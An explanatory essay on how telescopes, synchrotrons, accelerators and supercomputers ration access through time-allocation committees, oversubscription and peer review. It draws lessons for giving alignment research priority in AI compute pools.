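# How shared scientific facilities allocate access, and what this suggests for giving alignment research priority in AI compute pools

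## Shared facilities and how access to them is rationed

A shared facility is a costly scientific instrument or computer that outside researchers can apply to use free of charge. Large telescopes, synchrotrons, particle accelerators and national supercomputers mostly work this way. Because users don't pay, price does not limit demand, and someone has to judge how to ration the time. Usually a time-allocation committee of scientists who know the relevant fields ranks the applications and recommends who should get time, and a director or management board then decides. More recently, governments, companies and charities have begun to allocate AI computing power in much the same way, and they could give some kinds of AI research priority over others.

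### Four kinds of facility

Large telescopes can observe objects too faint or too distant for smaller instruments, and they are shared mainly because of their cost. *How to access astronomical observation facilities?* (De Becker, 2026) puts the capital cost of the twin Keck telescopes in Hawaii at $405 million in 2019 dollars and that of ALMA, an array of radio dishes in Chile, at $803 million. Running a telescope adds several per cent of its capital cost every year. Some observatories reserve their time for the institutes or countries that paid for them, but most of the leading ones accept applications from anywhere. Observatories on the ground usually allocate time in nights or hours. The Hubble Space Telescope's time is allocated in orbits of the Earth, each lasting about an hour and a half, and the James Webb Space Telescope's in hours. Some applicants in Hubble's 2026 round also requested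 time on a partner observatory, so *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz, 2026) lists requests in kiloseconds, nights and hours as well as orbits. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore runs the selection for both space telescopes. Panels of astronomers advise the institute's director, who makes the final allocation, according to STScI's *Science Policies Group Review Process*.

A synchrotron is a ring in which electrons circulate at almost the speed of light. Magnets bend their path, and as the electrons turn they give off very bright X-rays, which travel down pipes to experimental stations called beamlines. Each beamline suits a particular sort of measurement. The users come from most of the sciences. At Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron, researchers recently X-rayed the fossil flipper of a marine reptile that lived 183 million years ago, mapped the iron in particles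 from Antarctic meltwater and watched soil give way around a model root. Users get time in shifts, normally of eight hours. Diamond's staff delivered 17,424 shifts to 4,837 research users in a year, according to Diamond Light Source's *Annual review 2025-26*. Those shifts add up to almost sixteen times the number of hours in a year, because many beamlines run at once. Committees of outside scientists rank the proposals for time. In an account from the Steven R. Schofield Research Group (2026) at University College London, a member of a Swiss synchrotron's committee describes reading around 20 proposals in each half-yearly round, on subjects as varied as magnetic materials, energy storage and the carbon in soil.

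A synchrotron is a particle accelerator, but physicists generally reserve the term "particle accelerator" for machines whose users study the particles themselves. These machines bring protons, electrons or heavier nuclei close to the speed of light and smash them into one another or into a fixed target, while detectors record what flies out. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider, in a tunnel 27 kilometres round at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. No university could build such a machine, and an experiment on it can occupy thousands of physicists for decades. Access is allocated in beam time, the hours, days or weeks for which the accelerator supplies particles to an experiment. An advisory committee of physicists assesses proposals and the laboratory's management approves them, and a single decision may commit part of the machine for years.

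A national supercomputer consists of thousands of linked computers, called nodes, that work on one problem together. Scientists use it to simulate things they cannot easily test, such as the plasma inside a fusion reactor or the movements of a virus's outer proteins. Time is usually allocated in node-hours, each of which is one hour's use of one node. In the United States, the largest allocations for open science come through INCITE, a Department of Energy programme that gives out 60% of the available time on the department's leading machines, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne. INCITE's awards committee chooses projects based on peer review and a technical check by each computing centre. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) lists 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier for a study of HIV's envelope protein and 1,100,000 for the design of a fusion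 pilot plant. Frontier has more than 9,000 nodes, so a million node-hours would occupy the whole machine for between four and five days. Applicants must need computing time on that scale. The work INCITE selects typically cannot run anywhere else, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*.

### Compute pools and alignment research

An AI compute pool is computing power, owned or donated, that an organisation allocates to researchers for AI work. AI systems learn and run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and the usual unit of allocation is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one GPU. A node of a modern supercomputer typically contains several GPUs, so node-hours and GPU-hours measure much the same thing, and supercomputing facilities and AI compute pools overlap. For example, one INCITE award for 2026 gave a researcher at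 the University of Michigan a million node-hours on Aurora to build AI models of materials.

An AI researcher whom a compute pool turns down can rent GPUs from a cloud company, given enough money, but an astronomer whom the Webb telescope's committee turns down has no equivalent telescope to rent. Free computing power therefore makes the most difference to researchers who can't afford to rent it, and perhaps very little to those who can.

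Alignment research is research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight. In one common kind of study, researchers train a language model to misbehave in a known way, then test whether a method can detect or remove the fault. Other researchers trace which of a model's internal calculations lead it to a given answer. This work can need a great deal of computing power, because a small model may not show the behaviour being studied. The boundary of alignment research is disputed, partly because training a model to follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. One organisation could classify such a project as alignment research and another as product development. Anyone who wants to give alignment research priority therefore has to define it, and applicants may describe their projects to fit the definition.

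### How scarce the time is

The standard measure of scarcity is oversubscription, which De Becker defines as the total time requested in all proposals divided by the time available in the period. When this ratio is 6 to 1, a committee can grant about one requested hour in six.

Webb is the most oversubscribed of the big observatories. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026) report in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* that astronomers asked for 99,782 hours in Cycle 5, the observing year that began in July 2026, and the director approved 8,009, or one hour in every 12.5. The ratio has risen quickly from about nine to one in the round that Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024) covered. Cycle 5 is the latest round with results, and STScI (2026) schedules the Cycle 6 decisions for the second half of March 2027. For Hubble, Hamanowicz counted requests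 for 20,487 orbits in the spring of 2026, and STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* offered up to 2,700, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Time on ground-based telescopes is usually easier to get. De Becker puts the ratio of time requested to time available between 2 and 5 for the Very Large Telescope in Chile and between 1.5 and 3.5 for the two Gemini telescopes.

Synchrotrons tend to be less crowded, but an average for the whole ring can mislead because demand varies between stations. MAX IV, the Swedish synchrotron, received 497 proposals for spring 2026 and accepted 177. Its Bloch beamline received 5.56 proposals for each one accepted, and its FinEstBeAMS beamline only 1.57. (MAX IV counts proposals, whereas De Becker's definition counts time, so these ratios are not strictly comparable with Webb's.) The spread is as wide at the Advanced Light Source in California.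 Its *general user proposal score statistics* show that in the first half of 2026 one infrared station could grant 94% of the shifts users requested, while a station for studying surfaces and materials could grant 27%. Scientists compete for a particular station, so a director who wanted to favour a subject would have far more power to do so at some stations than at others.

INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and awarded time to 75 projects. That is roughly half, a higher success rate than Webb's. But INCITE also warns that it may consider a request too small if it is below a fifth of the average award, and a rule like that reduces the number of proposals before any committee meets. A low ratio of proposals to awards can mean that time is plentiful or that few people are in a position to apply.

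High ratios also need careful interpretation. Applying takes a good deal of writing but no money, so the hours applicants request only loosely indicate how much they need them. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz remind applicants that selection is "not a lottery" in which more entries mean better odds, and add that the astronomers who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 won nothing. Observatories also have little reason to discourage demand. De Becker remarks that they "love high oversubscription" because a long queue helps them justify their funding.

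How far a director can favour one subject depends as much on the quality of the rejected proposals as on their number. De Becker reckons that a few per cent of proposals are weak, about as many are excellent, and the remaining 80 to 90% are good or very good. He gives no count to support this, but if it is anywhere near right, a director with twelve hours of requests for each available hour could strongly favour one subject before having to accept poor work. A director of a beamline with only 1.57 hours of requests for each available hour would have much less choice.

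### What "steering" can mean

Most facilities do not aim to favour a particular subject. Physics Today found that the overriding criterion was scientific impact, whatever the field. When people say that access "steers" science, they may mean that it changes which proposals facilities accept, which proposals scientists write, or what a whole field studies. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

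Selection among the proposals received is the easiest to observe because the facility holds the records. At Webb, selection hardly changes the balance between subjects. Each panel starts with hours proportional to the time its applicants requested, and STScI (2026) described the spread of topics in the Cycle 5 programme as one that "matches the submitted proposals". Under this rule, the mix depends on how much time applicants request in each subject, which astronomers call proposal pressure. By contrast, at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, structural biologists accounted for 13% of the shifts requested in 2023 and 22% of those allocated, based on figures in ESRF's *Highlights 2023*. Environmental scientists accounted for 3% of requests and 2% of allocations. The mix of beamlines may explain much of this gap, rather than a preference for biology, because shifts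 on a beamline built for protein crystals are of little use to someone studying polluted soil.

Scientists may also change what they propose because they expect the facility to favour certain subjects. For Cycle 5, STScI introduced an initiative for long-term monitoring and received 49 proposals under it. Some applicants may have devised new projects in response, while others may have put the initiative's name on projects they would have submitted anyway (called relabelling here). We can't tell how many did each from the total alone, without knowing what the applicants would have submitted if there had been no initiative.

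A change in what a whole field studies is larger and slower. It involves the questions researchers pursue on all their instruments, the students they train and the papers they publish, even if they never apply to the facility. Access can change a field only by producing additional research, meaning work that nobody would have done without it.

A facility can change its own programme without changing how much of each kind of research gets done, as an invented example shows. Suppose two similar telescopes, North and South, each offer 100 nights a year. Comet researchers have enough work for 60 nights and get 20 at North and 40 at South; galaxy researchers use the other 140. North's director decides to favour comet research and gives it all 60 nights. The director can then report that comet time at North has tripled. But the comet researchers no longer need South, so their 40 nights there go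 to the galaxy researchers whom North displaced. Across both telescopes, comet research still gets 60 nights and galaxy research 140, and the same people make the same observations at different sites.

The outcome would be different if North were the only telescope able to observe comets, or if the comet researchers had good ideas for 100 nights of observing but had lacked the telescope time to pursue them. So whether the people who control a scarce instrument can direct research depends partly on what applicants could do elsewhere and how much worthwhile work they have waiting.

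Giving alignment research priority in a compute pool raises the same question of whether it would produce research that would not otherwise exist. A laboratory that had already budgeted for an alignment project's processors could use the pool's instead and spend the money on something else. The pool's records would show a successful alignment grant, just as they would for a team that could not have started without one.

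## How committees turn proposals into telescope time

Astronomers on time-allocation committees spend weeks judging which proposals in a subject are best, but the total time the subject gets depends largely on how much its researchers requested. Hubble's Cycle 33, the observing year that ran from November 2025 to October 2026, is an example.

### One Hubble round

The round began in December 2024, when STScI published its *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals*. The call offered up to 2,600 orbits, divided in advance by project size: about 1,300 for projects of up to 34 orbits, 650 for medium projects (35 to 74 orbits) and 650 for the largest.

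Astronomers submitted 833 proposals by the deadline on 10 April 2025. According to STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025), 33 of them broke the institute's rules. Twenty exceeded page limits that the institute had just cut roughly in half, and five failed to hide who the applicants were. The remaining 800, with requests totaling 17,647 orbits, went to reviewers.

Applicants choose a subject category, which normally determines the panel that reads their proposal. Hubble's Cycle 33 had eight panels, covering the solar system, exoplanets (planets around other stars), stars, stellar populations, galaxies, the gas around and between galaxies, supermassive black holes, and sudden high-energy events such as stellar explosions. In *Hubble Cycle 33 Science Highlights*, Reid, Watkins and López-Morales (2025) count 282 reviewers in all. Most requests for 15 orbits or fewer each went to five outside experts,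 who submitted grades without meeting. The panels discussed most of the rest.

Reviewers grade each Hubble proposal from 1 (best) to 5 on three equally weighted criteria. The first is the project's likely impact on its own subfield, which STScI defines narrowly. For a project on the icy bodies beyond Neptune, the subfield is the study of those bodies, not solar system astronomy in general. The second criterion is the project's impact on other areas of astronomy. The third is whether the project is feasible and needs Hubble.

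*HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation* (Peeples, 2026) describes the steps for the following round, which had the same structure. Four or five panelists first grade each proposal independently. A panelist typically grades 25 to 40 proposals and can expect to spend 30 to 45 minutes on each, so the reading alone may take 12 to 30 hours. The institute's staff then average the grades and drop the lowest-ranked proposals, a step called triage. Each panelist may ask to rescue one proposal, but rescued proposals very rarely win time. In Cycle 33, triage removed 28 of the 98 medium proposals, and 12 of the 98 were eventually accepted.

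The panel then meets by video for four days. For each proposal, anyone with a conflict of interest leaves the call, a lead reviewer summarises it, and the others discuss it without comparing it with any other. Everyone present except the chair and vice-chair then grades it again. The new averages produce a ranked list, which the panel may reorder by comparing neighbouring proposals in pairs, for instance to keep one topic from filling the top. Each panel has a fixed number of orbits for small projects, and the approval line falls where those orbits run out. Medium projects above the line draw on a separate allotment first. The panel ranks enough proposals to use twice its allocation, so staff know which come next if more orbits become available.

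The panelists learn who wrote the proposals above the cutoff line only after the ranking is final. They may then report that a team lacks the necessary expertise. Such a report cannot change the ranking, but the director may take it into account.

An executive committee, made up mainly of the panels' chairs and vice-chairs, ranks the largest projects from all eight subjects against one another. For Cycle 33, the director then made the final choice, and in July 2025 the institute announced 151 accepted proposals and 2,731 orbits, or 19% of the proposals and 15.5% of the orbits requested. The largest projects accepted included a 149-orbit census of small galaxies orbiting larger ones and an 80-orbit study of metals escaping from very hot planets. Successful teams had until mid-August to submit detailed observing plans. Staff check these plans and fit them into the telescope's schedule, but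 Peeples warns panelists that some highly ranked projects may be impossible to schedule.

The largest projects received 26% of the orbits, medium ones 24% and smaller ones 50%, almost exactly the split set in the call. The institute divides the time by project size because committees left to themselves choose small projects. Reid (2015), in *Time Allocation Strategies*, recounts that in Hubble's first eight cycles, when panels ranked projects of every size together, only five projects of more than 100 orbits succeeded, and they took 4.4% of the time. Reid thinks this happened because committees like to please as many applicants as they can. The institute gave large projects their own allocation from Cycle 9 and medium ones theirs from Cycle 21. So the people who design a review can change which projects a telescope carries out without telling any reviewer to grade differently.

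### ESO's single list for each telescope

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs the Very Large Telescope and several others in Chile, has used a different method to combine its panels' results. *Gender Systematics in Telescope Time Allocation at ESO* (Patat, 2016) describes the method used at the time. ESO had 13 panels of six astronomers. Each astronomer graded proposals privately, and staff adjusted the grades so that every reviewer had the same average and the same spread. This kept proposals from losing out because they had a harsh reviewer. Staff then removed the bottom 30%, measured by observing time. The panels discussed the remaining proposals and graded them again in secret.

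ESO staff adjusted the final grades a second time, so that every panel had the same average and spread, and then merged the proposals into one ranked list for each telescope instead of giving each panel its own allocation. Lower grades are better, as at Hubble. Suppose a panel on stars gives an average grade of 2.0 and a panel on galaxies gives 2.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. A star proposal graded 1.6 and a galaxy proposal graded 2.2 are both one standard deviation better than their panel's average, so they tie on the merged list.

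The adjustment removes differences in how strict the panels are. It would also remove a real difference in quality, because staff can't tell from the grades whether the galaxy panel was harsh or had weaker proposals. If each panel's grades have a similar spread, about the same fraction of every panel's proposals will make the cut. A subject's share of the time then roughly matches its share of the requests, much as if each panel had received a proportional allocation at the start. The match is looser on any one telescope, since a panel's best proposals may all need the same instrument. Staff also have to consider where targets are in the sky and what weather the observations need, so two requests with the same grade can have different outcomes.

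### Applicants as reviewers

Panels became harder to run as the number of proposals grew. Michael Merrifield, an astronomer, had 113 ESO applications to review when he and Donald Saari, a mathematician who studies voting, began looking for an alternative. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) proposed that applicants review each other's proposals, a system now called distributed peer review.

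In one scheme, each lead applicant ranks a handful of other proposals from the same subfield. Anyone who doesn't return a ranking has their own proposal disqualified. Proposals earn points for their place in each ranking, so in a list of four, first place earns three points, second place two, third place one and last place zero. Each proposal's total from all its reviewers determines its place in the overall ranking.

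Applicants who review their competitors have a reason to mark them down. To counter this, Merrifield and Saari ask reviewers to predict how the community would rank the proposals, whatever their own preferences, and reward accurate predictions. They score a reviewer by adding up how many places each proposal sits from its position in the overall ranking, dividing by the largest possible total and subtracting the result from one. If a reviewer ranks four proposals A, B, C, D and the overall order is B, A, C, D, two proposals are each one place out. The largest possible total for four proposals is eight, so the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Exactly reversing the overall order would score zero. Reviewers who score well have their own proposals moved a few places up the final list, and those who score badly have theirs moved down. A reviewer who deliberately marks down a strong rival is therefore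 likely to hurt their own application.

Merrifield and Saari tested the idea in a simulation with 100 applicants, none of whom could distinguish between proposals within ten places of each other in true merit. When each applicant reviewed eight proposals, the errors in the combined ranking were about as large as that uncertainty. They suggested limiting the reward to around ten places because a shift that small is within the same uncertainty.

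The reward risks producing what they called "conservative mediocrity". A reviewer who admires a speculative proposal but expects others to dislike it does better by ranking it low. They proposed telling all reviewers to favour exciting, speculative work, so that each would expect the others to do so. It is hard to say whether that would be enough, because it depends on reviewers believing that their colleagues will follow the instruction.

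Observatories adopted distributed review gradually. Gemini used it for a fast-track scheme limited to 10% of its time. ESO ran a trial in 2018 alongside its normal panels, which still decided who got time. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues describe the trial in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). They report that 172 applicants volunteered to review eight proposals each, and 167 finished. They also asked applicants to rate the comments they received, and suggested that observatories might one day reward helpful reviewers, which is a different incentive from rewarding agreement. By 2024 about half of ESO's proposals went through distributed review, according to Physics Today.

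ALMA has gone furthest with this method, which it tried in 2019 and now uses for nearly all of its roughly 1,700 proposals a year, about 240 of which win time. The exceptions are requests to its director and the 40 or so largest projects, such as those needing more than 50 hours on its main array. John Carpenter, who introduced the system there, told Physics Today that panels would have needed 150 people reading about 100 proposals each. Software now matches proposals to reviewers, and ALMA disqualifies any team that does not return its reviews. Reviewers can revise their assessments after seeing one another's, but they do so in only about 8% of cases, so there is little to replace a panel's discussion. Some astronomers also complain that it is hard to find knowledgeable reviewers for projects outside the mainstream. Nando Patat, who runs ESO's proposal office, disagrees, saying that a large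 pool of applicants makes experts easier to find. Both could be right, since a large pool can still contain few experts on rare subjects.

### How demand sets each subject's share

None of these methods settles how much a study of quasars is worth compared with a study of exoplanets. Merrifield and Saari thought there was "absolutely no rational basis" for such a comparison. Observatories mostly avoid the comparison by letting the demand for time in each field determine that field's share.

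In the simplest version, each field's share of the available time equals its share of the hours requested. Suppose three fields request 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 hours, and 2,000 are available. Each field gets a fifth of what it requested. If the smallest field then doubles its request, the total rises to 11,000 hours and every field gets about 18% of what it requested.

| Field | First request (hours) | Time received | Second request (hours) | Time received |
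|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 1,091 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 600 | 3,000 | 545 |
| Smallest | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 364 |

The smallest field gains 164 hours from the other two, though nobody has decided that its science has become more important. The calculation also doesn't account for the quality of proposals. If every proposal in the smallest field were outstanding and most in the largest were dull, both fields would have the same success rate.

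Hubble's rule was slightly different when Reid described it in 2015. Each panel's share of orbits depended equally on the number of proposals and the number of orbits requested. This reduces the effect of asking for more time per project. In the example, suppose each field's share of the proposals initially matches its share of the requested hours. If the smallest field doubles its requested hours without writing any more proposals, it has 18% of the requested hours but still 10% of the proposals. The average is 14%, so it gets 282 hours instead of 364.

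Later steps tend to preserve the pattern. Panels usually have some orbits left over because the next proposal on the list is too big to fit. *HST Cycle 32* (Watkins and Peeples, 2024) tells panelists that the institute pools these orbits and redistributes them to make success rates as even as possible across subjects. At Webb, the close match between proposals and selection in Cycle 5 also appeared in Cycle 4, according to an STScI statement reprinted in *STScI Announces The JWST Cycle 4 General Observer Program* (Cowing, 2025).

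There is a reasonable argument for working this way. Reid cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that there is no absolute standard for the significance of research, so the fairest way to set priorities is to find out what people collectively prefer. Requests for time are a rough poll of astronomers' preferences, and using them spares the director from ruling on which subjects matter most. But when a subject has many established researchers, they can submit many more proposals, which gives that subject more weight in the poll.

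A young field's share of time depends heavily on which requests the observatory counts. If it counts those in the current round, the share can grow quickly. In the example, a second doubling of the field's requests, to 4,000 hours, would bring it 615 hours. But Merrifield and Saari remarked in 2009 that observatories tended to divide time according to the historical record of applications or hours. Under that rule, the smallest field would still get 200 hours in the round when it first asked for 2,000. Its success rate would drop to 10% while the other two fields kept theirs at 20%. Some newcomers who were just trying the field out might reasonably return to their old subject, and the next round's record would then understate how much interest there had been.

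Even when the shares are up to date, a small allocation limits what a field can attempt. Reid found that a proposal's chances fell sharply once it needed more than about a quarter of its panel's time. If each field had its own panel, that threshold would be roughly 50 hours in the smallest field and 300 in the largest. Young fields often need a big survey to find out what is there, but their panels have the least time to give one. Hubble's separate allocation for large projects gives these fields another route, though they then have to persuade a committee drawn from every subject.

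Proportional allocation gives each subject a share of telescope time based on how much its researchers request. A director who thinks a neglected subject deserves more than its researchers request must override the formula by reserving time for it or using discretionary time.

### Where unusual proposals land

The formula works by subject, and observatory staff decide what counts as one. *The Proposal Auto-Categorizer and Manager for Time Allocation Review at Space Telescope* (Strolger, Porter and colleagues, 2017) traces how Hubble's categories have changed. Staff split categories that attract many proposals and merge those that attract few into related ones. Extrasolar planets became a category in Cycle 17, after astronauts had installed a camera that could help study the planets' atmospheres, but they shared a panel with the solar system until Cycle 24. More recently, the institute added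 a panel for high-energy events because demand had risen. For Cycle 33 it dropped the panel for large-scale structure, the arrangement of matter across the universe, but said it still welcomed proposals on the subject.

When a field has its own panel, specialists allocate a protected share of the time. A field inside a broader panel competes with other fields for the same orbits, and Reid notes that panels have some latitude to rebalance between topics. That latitude could help or hurt a promising newcomer, depending on who sits on the panel.

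The institute recruits most panelists months before the deadline, so it has to guess what they will read. When Strolger and colleagues wrote, recruitment also heavily favoured people who had served before or had recently won time, and a new field has few of either. The team built software that compared the words in panelists' recent papers with those in past proposals, and tried it on 123 members of the Cycle 24 panels. It rated 44% as experts in their panel's subject and ten as poor matches, although some of the ten may have published too little for the software to classify. The team thought non-specialists reviewed just as rigorously and were often better at asking why a project mattered to anyone else, but someone proposing an unfamiliar technique may still prefer a reviewer who knows whether it works.

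Staff typically move about 10% of proposals out of the category the applicants chose, most often among stellar populations, galaxies and cosmology, where the boundaries are vague. They moved 85 in Cycle 24, and for about ten of these the applicants, the staff and the software each chose a different category. These projects had several goals in different areas.

One project accepted in Cycle 33 aims to do precision cosmology with an exploding star whose light gravity has bent and delayed on its way to Earth. Cosmology no longer has a panel, and Peeples lists exploding stars under stellar physics and the bending of light under galaxies, so such a proposal could fit either panel. Because the institute tries to keep success rates even, the proposal should face similar odds on both if their reviewers are equally receptive. But specialists in stars and galaxies may well disagree about whether it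 would be a major advance in its field, and that judgement accounts for a third of its grade.

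## How reliably committees pick the best proposals

Reviewers disagree about conventional proposals as well as unusual ones. If they disagree so much that a committee can barely tell which of two proposals is better, a director gives up little by choosing the lower-ranked one for its subject.

### How far referees agree

Patat (2018), in *Peer-Review Under Review*, analysed 142,289 grades that 527 ESO referees gave to almost 15,000 proposals over eight years, before their panels met. The average correlation between two referees on the same panel was 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. When one referee placed a proposal in the best quarter, another did the same 34% of the time and put it in the worst quarter about 17% of the time. Random grading would give 25% for each. In the two middle quarters, agreement was 26 or 27%, barely better than chance.

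Each of ESO's panels graded different proposals, so Patat split each six-member panel into two groups of three, in all ten possible ways, and compared the groups' rankings. On average, the groups agreed on 43% of the best quarter and about 30% of each middle quarter. They agreed on only 22% of the top tenth, where chance would give 10%, although many astronomers believe that any panel would recognise the very best proposals.

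Patat built a simulation to estimate what a second full panel would have chosen. Each proposal has a "true grade", the average that a very large number of referees would give it, and each referee's grade is the true grade plus random error. The simulation fitted the ESO data when the errors were 1.7 times as spread out as the true grades. In it, two six-member panels would agree on 55% of the best quarter of proposals, and their grades would have a correlation of about 0.62. A panel would place a proposal whose true grade is in the best quarter there 64% of the time. Adding referees would raise agreement between panels slowly, to 62% of the best quarter with ten members each and 86% with 100.

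An experiment at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, supports the model. The organisers sent 166 papers to two committees and asked each to accept 22.5%. The committees agreed on 43% of the papers they accepted, as Patat's simulation predicts for three referees per paper. Patat concedes that the idea of a true grade is debatable, because a proposal's value depends on its context and referees are not measuring instruments. Averaging the grades of more referees also does not remove a prejudice that most astronomers share.

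ALMA's figures are very similar. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, examined more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. When two reviewers had both read the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 56 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. The figure was the same for ALMA's old panels before discussion and for the applicants who review now. If grades roughly follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers' grades. Senior astronomers agreed with one another hardly more often than students did, so inexperience does not explain the disagreement. Each proposal now gets ten reviews, and 26% of proposals were ranked best in one reviewer's set and worst in another's.

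### What the panel meeting changes

Discussion changes many decisions. Patat found, in an analysis cited by Kerzendorf and colleagues, that 75% of the proposals in ESO's best quarter before the meeting stayed there afterwards. About 20% fell to the second quarter and 5% to the third. At ALMA, Carpenter and Corvillón estimate that discussion moved 31% of the proposals in the top 15% out of that group. Reviewers also agreed more after discussion, preferring the same proposal in 63 to 71% of pairs.

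A panel can agree more after discussion without becoming more accurate. Participants at an ESO workshop discussed how panelists can correct each other's misunderstandings, but may also change their minds to conform or because a prestigious colleague challenges them (Jerabkova, Primas and colleagues, 2024). A better test of accuracy is whether discussion moves a panel's ranking closer to an independent panel's. ESO's 2018 trial of distributed review allows a rough version of this test. Before the ESO panels met, they and the distributed reviewers agreed on 37% of the top quarter of proposals. After the meetings, they agreed on 26%, about what chance would give. The second comparison covers only 136 proposals, and chance could easily shift the result by ten percentage points, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, the trial provides no evidence that discussion brought the panels closer to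 an independent view.

### Committee rank and later citations

Some researchers have compared committees' rankings with what the projects later achieved. In *The Effectiveness of the Canada-France-Hawaii Telescope*, Crabtree and Bryson matched 22 papers published between 1997 and 1999 to the proposals behind them, then predicted how many citations each paper would eventually collect. Apart from one project that did well on both measures, the better-ranked proposals had slightly lower predicted citation counts. Their counts were also close to one another, while those of the lower-ranked proposals varied widely and a few were far higher. Crabtree and Bryson wondered whether the committee had preferred "sure bets", but stressed that a result from 22 papers was very preliminary.

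All 22 projects had won time and produced a paper, which makes a relationship between grades and citations harder to see. Suppose grades and later citations have a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals, and a committee accepts the top sixth. Among the accepted proposals, the correlation would be only about 0.25, because their grades are so similar. In a sample of 22, a true correlation of 0.25 would produce a negative measured correlation about one time in eight. The Hawaiian result is therefore compatible with a committee that judges fairly well.

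Larger studies of medical grants reached opposite conclusions. *Study*, a news report by Williams for The Scientist, describes an analysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health in which the best-scored projects produced the most papers, citations and patents. *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success*, by Grens, describes another analysis of the agency's grants, which found that scores did not predict productivity. Both could be right if reviewers can distinguish strong proposals from mediocre ones but cannot rank the strong ones. Carpenter and Corvillón studied far more telescope proposals than Crabtree and Bryson, but did not examine later impact. Citations are an imperfect measure of impact, partly because publication statistics depend on how carefully each observatory records the papers that used its data, as *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) notes.

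The hardest problem is that nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced, even if the teams later use another telescope or return with better proposals. A committee that is excellent at excluding hopeless proposals can therefore look useless in a study of accepted ones. It could also reject important discoveries every year without anyone noticing. Rank can also affect results directly. ESO uses it to set priorities in the schedule, so a highly ranked project may earn more citations partly because it got more of its data. To measure a committee's judgement properly, an observatory would have to give time to a random sample of rejected proposals, and few directors would want to justify that to the applicants who lost time as a result.

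### Hiding applicants' identities

When reviewers know who is applying, their grades may reflect the applicant's reputation. Patat's 2016 study of gender found that, before ESO hid applicants' names, 22.0% of men's requests for telescope time and 16.0% of women's succeeded. Success also rose with seniority, from 13.2% for students to 18.3% for postdoctoral researchers and 23.4% for professional astronomers. The women applying were on average more junior, which by itself would have produced success rates of about 22.1% for men and 19.3% for women, a little under half of the actual gap. Patat could not tell whether senior astronomers wrote better proposals or reviewers deferred to them.

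Reviewers who can see a CV may make little use of the proposal. The Research on Research Institute's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) describes an experiment by the Dutch Research Council in a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. All the panelists saw a CV, but half saw the full proposal and half saw only a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text had no detectable effect on their rankings. A good summary may contain most of what matters, or the panelists may have been judging mainly the person.

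Hubble began hiding applicants' names from reviewers in 2018. STScI's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* says the aim was to focus reviewers on the science rather than the scientist. According to the blog post *new review process for hst* (2018), men's proposals for medium and large projects had a 24% success rate the year before, and women's had a 13% rate. In the first anonymous round, the rates were 8.0% for men and 8.7% for women.

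This evidence is weaker than it looks. ESA/Hubble reports that the anonymous round attracted 489 proposals and requests for about twelve times the orbits available. If the success rates apply to all 489, only about 40 proposals won time, and one or two different decisions could have given men the higher success rate again. The earlier figures also cover only the bigger projects and come from a much less competitive round. But Jerabkova and colleagues report that, in observatories' experience, proposals from women and early-career scientists fare better when reviewers don't know who wrote them.

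A comparison of this kind isn't possible for Webb because its reviewers haven't been shown applicants' names in any cycle, including the first. Tremblay, in *The JWST Cycle 1 TAC was great*, recalls that fellow panelists treated anonymity as "sacred" and concentrated entirely on the science. This is useful testimony about how the panel behaved, but it can't show whether anonymity changed the outcomes.

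Astronomers who had applied to ALMA in every cycle used to rank well above average, but much of that advantage disappeared under the new system. Carpenter and Corvillón attribute the decline to anonymity, because it began when ALMA first shuffled the names on proposals, before it replaced its panels. Reputation therefore probably explained part of the veterans' advantage. First-time applicants still rank lowest, though, so they may also write weaker proposals. Gender made no significant difference to rankings before or after the new system was introduced.

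Anonymity did not make ALMA's reviewers agree more often, and it may not remove every personal advantage. According to another blog post, *its not what you know its who you know* (2018), Jane Greaves of Cardiff University found that serving on a telescope committee roughly tripled an astronomer's chance of winning time. The advantage disappeared when the astronomer left the committee, so it probably did not come from learning to write better proposals.

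### Whether committees avoid risk

Critics often complain that peer review favours safe work. The philosopher Donald Gillies, whom Patat cites, argues that it protects mainstream research and stifles new ideas. It is much easier to measure whether committees avoid large projects than whether they avoid risky ones, and Reid (2015) showed that Hubble's committees avoided large projects until those projects got their own allocation. But a project's size doesn't reliably indicate its scientific risk, since even a two-hour observation can be risky and a large survey can be safe.

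Citations do not justify a preference for small projects. *ALMA publication statistics* (2026) found that projects differing a thousandfold in length earned essentially the same number of citations per hour of observing, although those under an hour earned very slightly more. Reviewers' preferences also seem to follow the facility's guidance. ALMA at first encouraged short requests, and after it began asking for more ambitious ones, proposals for 40 to 50 hours rose in the rankings. Carpenter and Corvillón think the change in guidance is the most likely reason.

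There is much less evidence about how committees treat risky ideas. The pattern in Crabtree and Bryson's 22 papers is suggestive, but they had no independent measure of how risky each project had looked beforehand. Carpenter and Corvillón found that about 87% of ALMA's subject keywords appeared among the top 15% of proposals, whether panels or applicants reviewed them. That suggests neither method excludes whole topics, but as they point out, it doesn't show how either method treats novel ideas within a topic.

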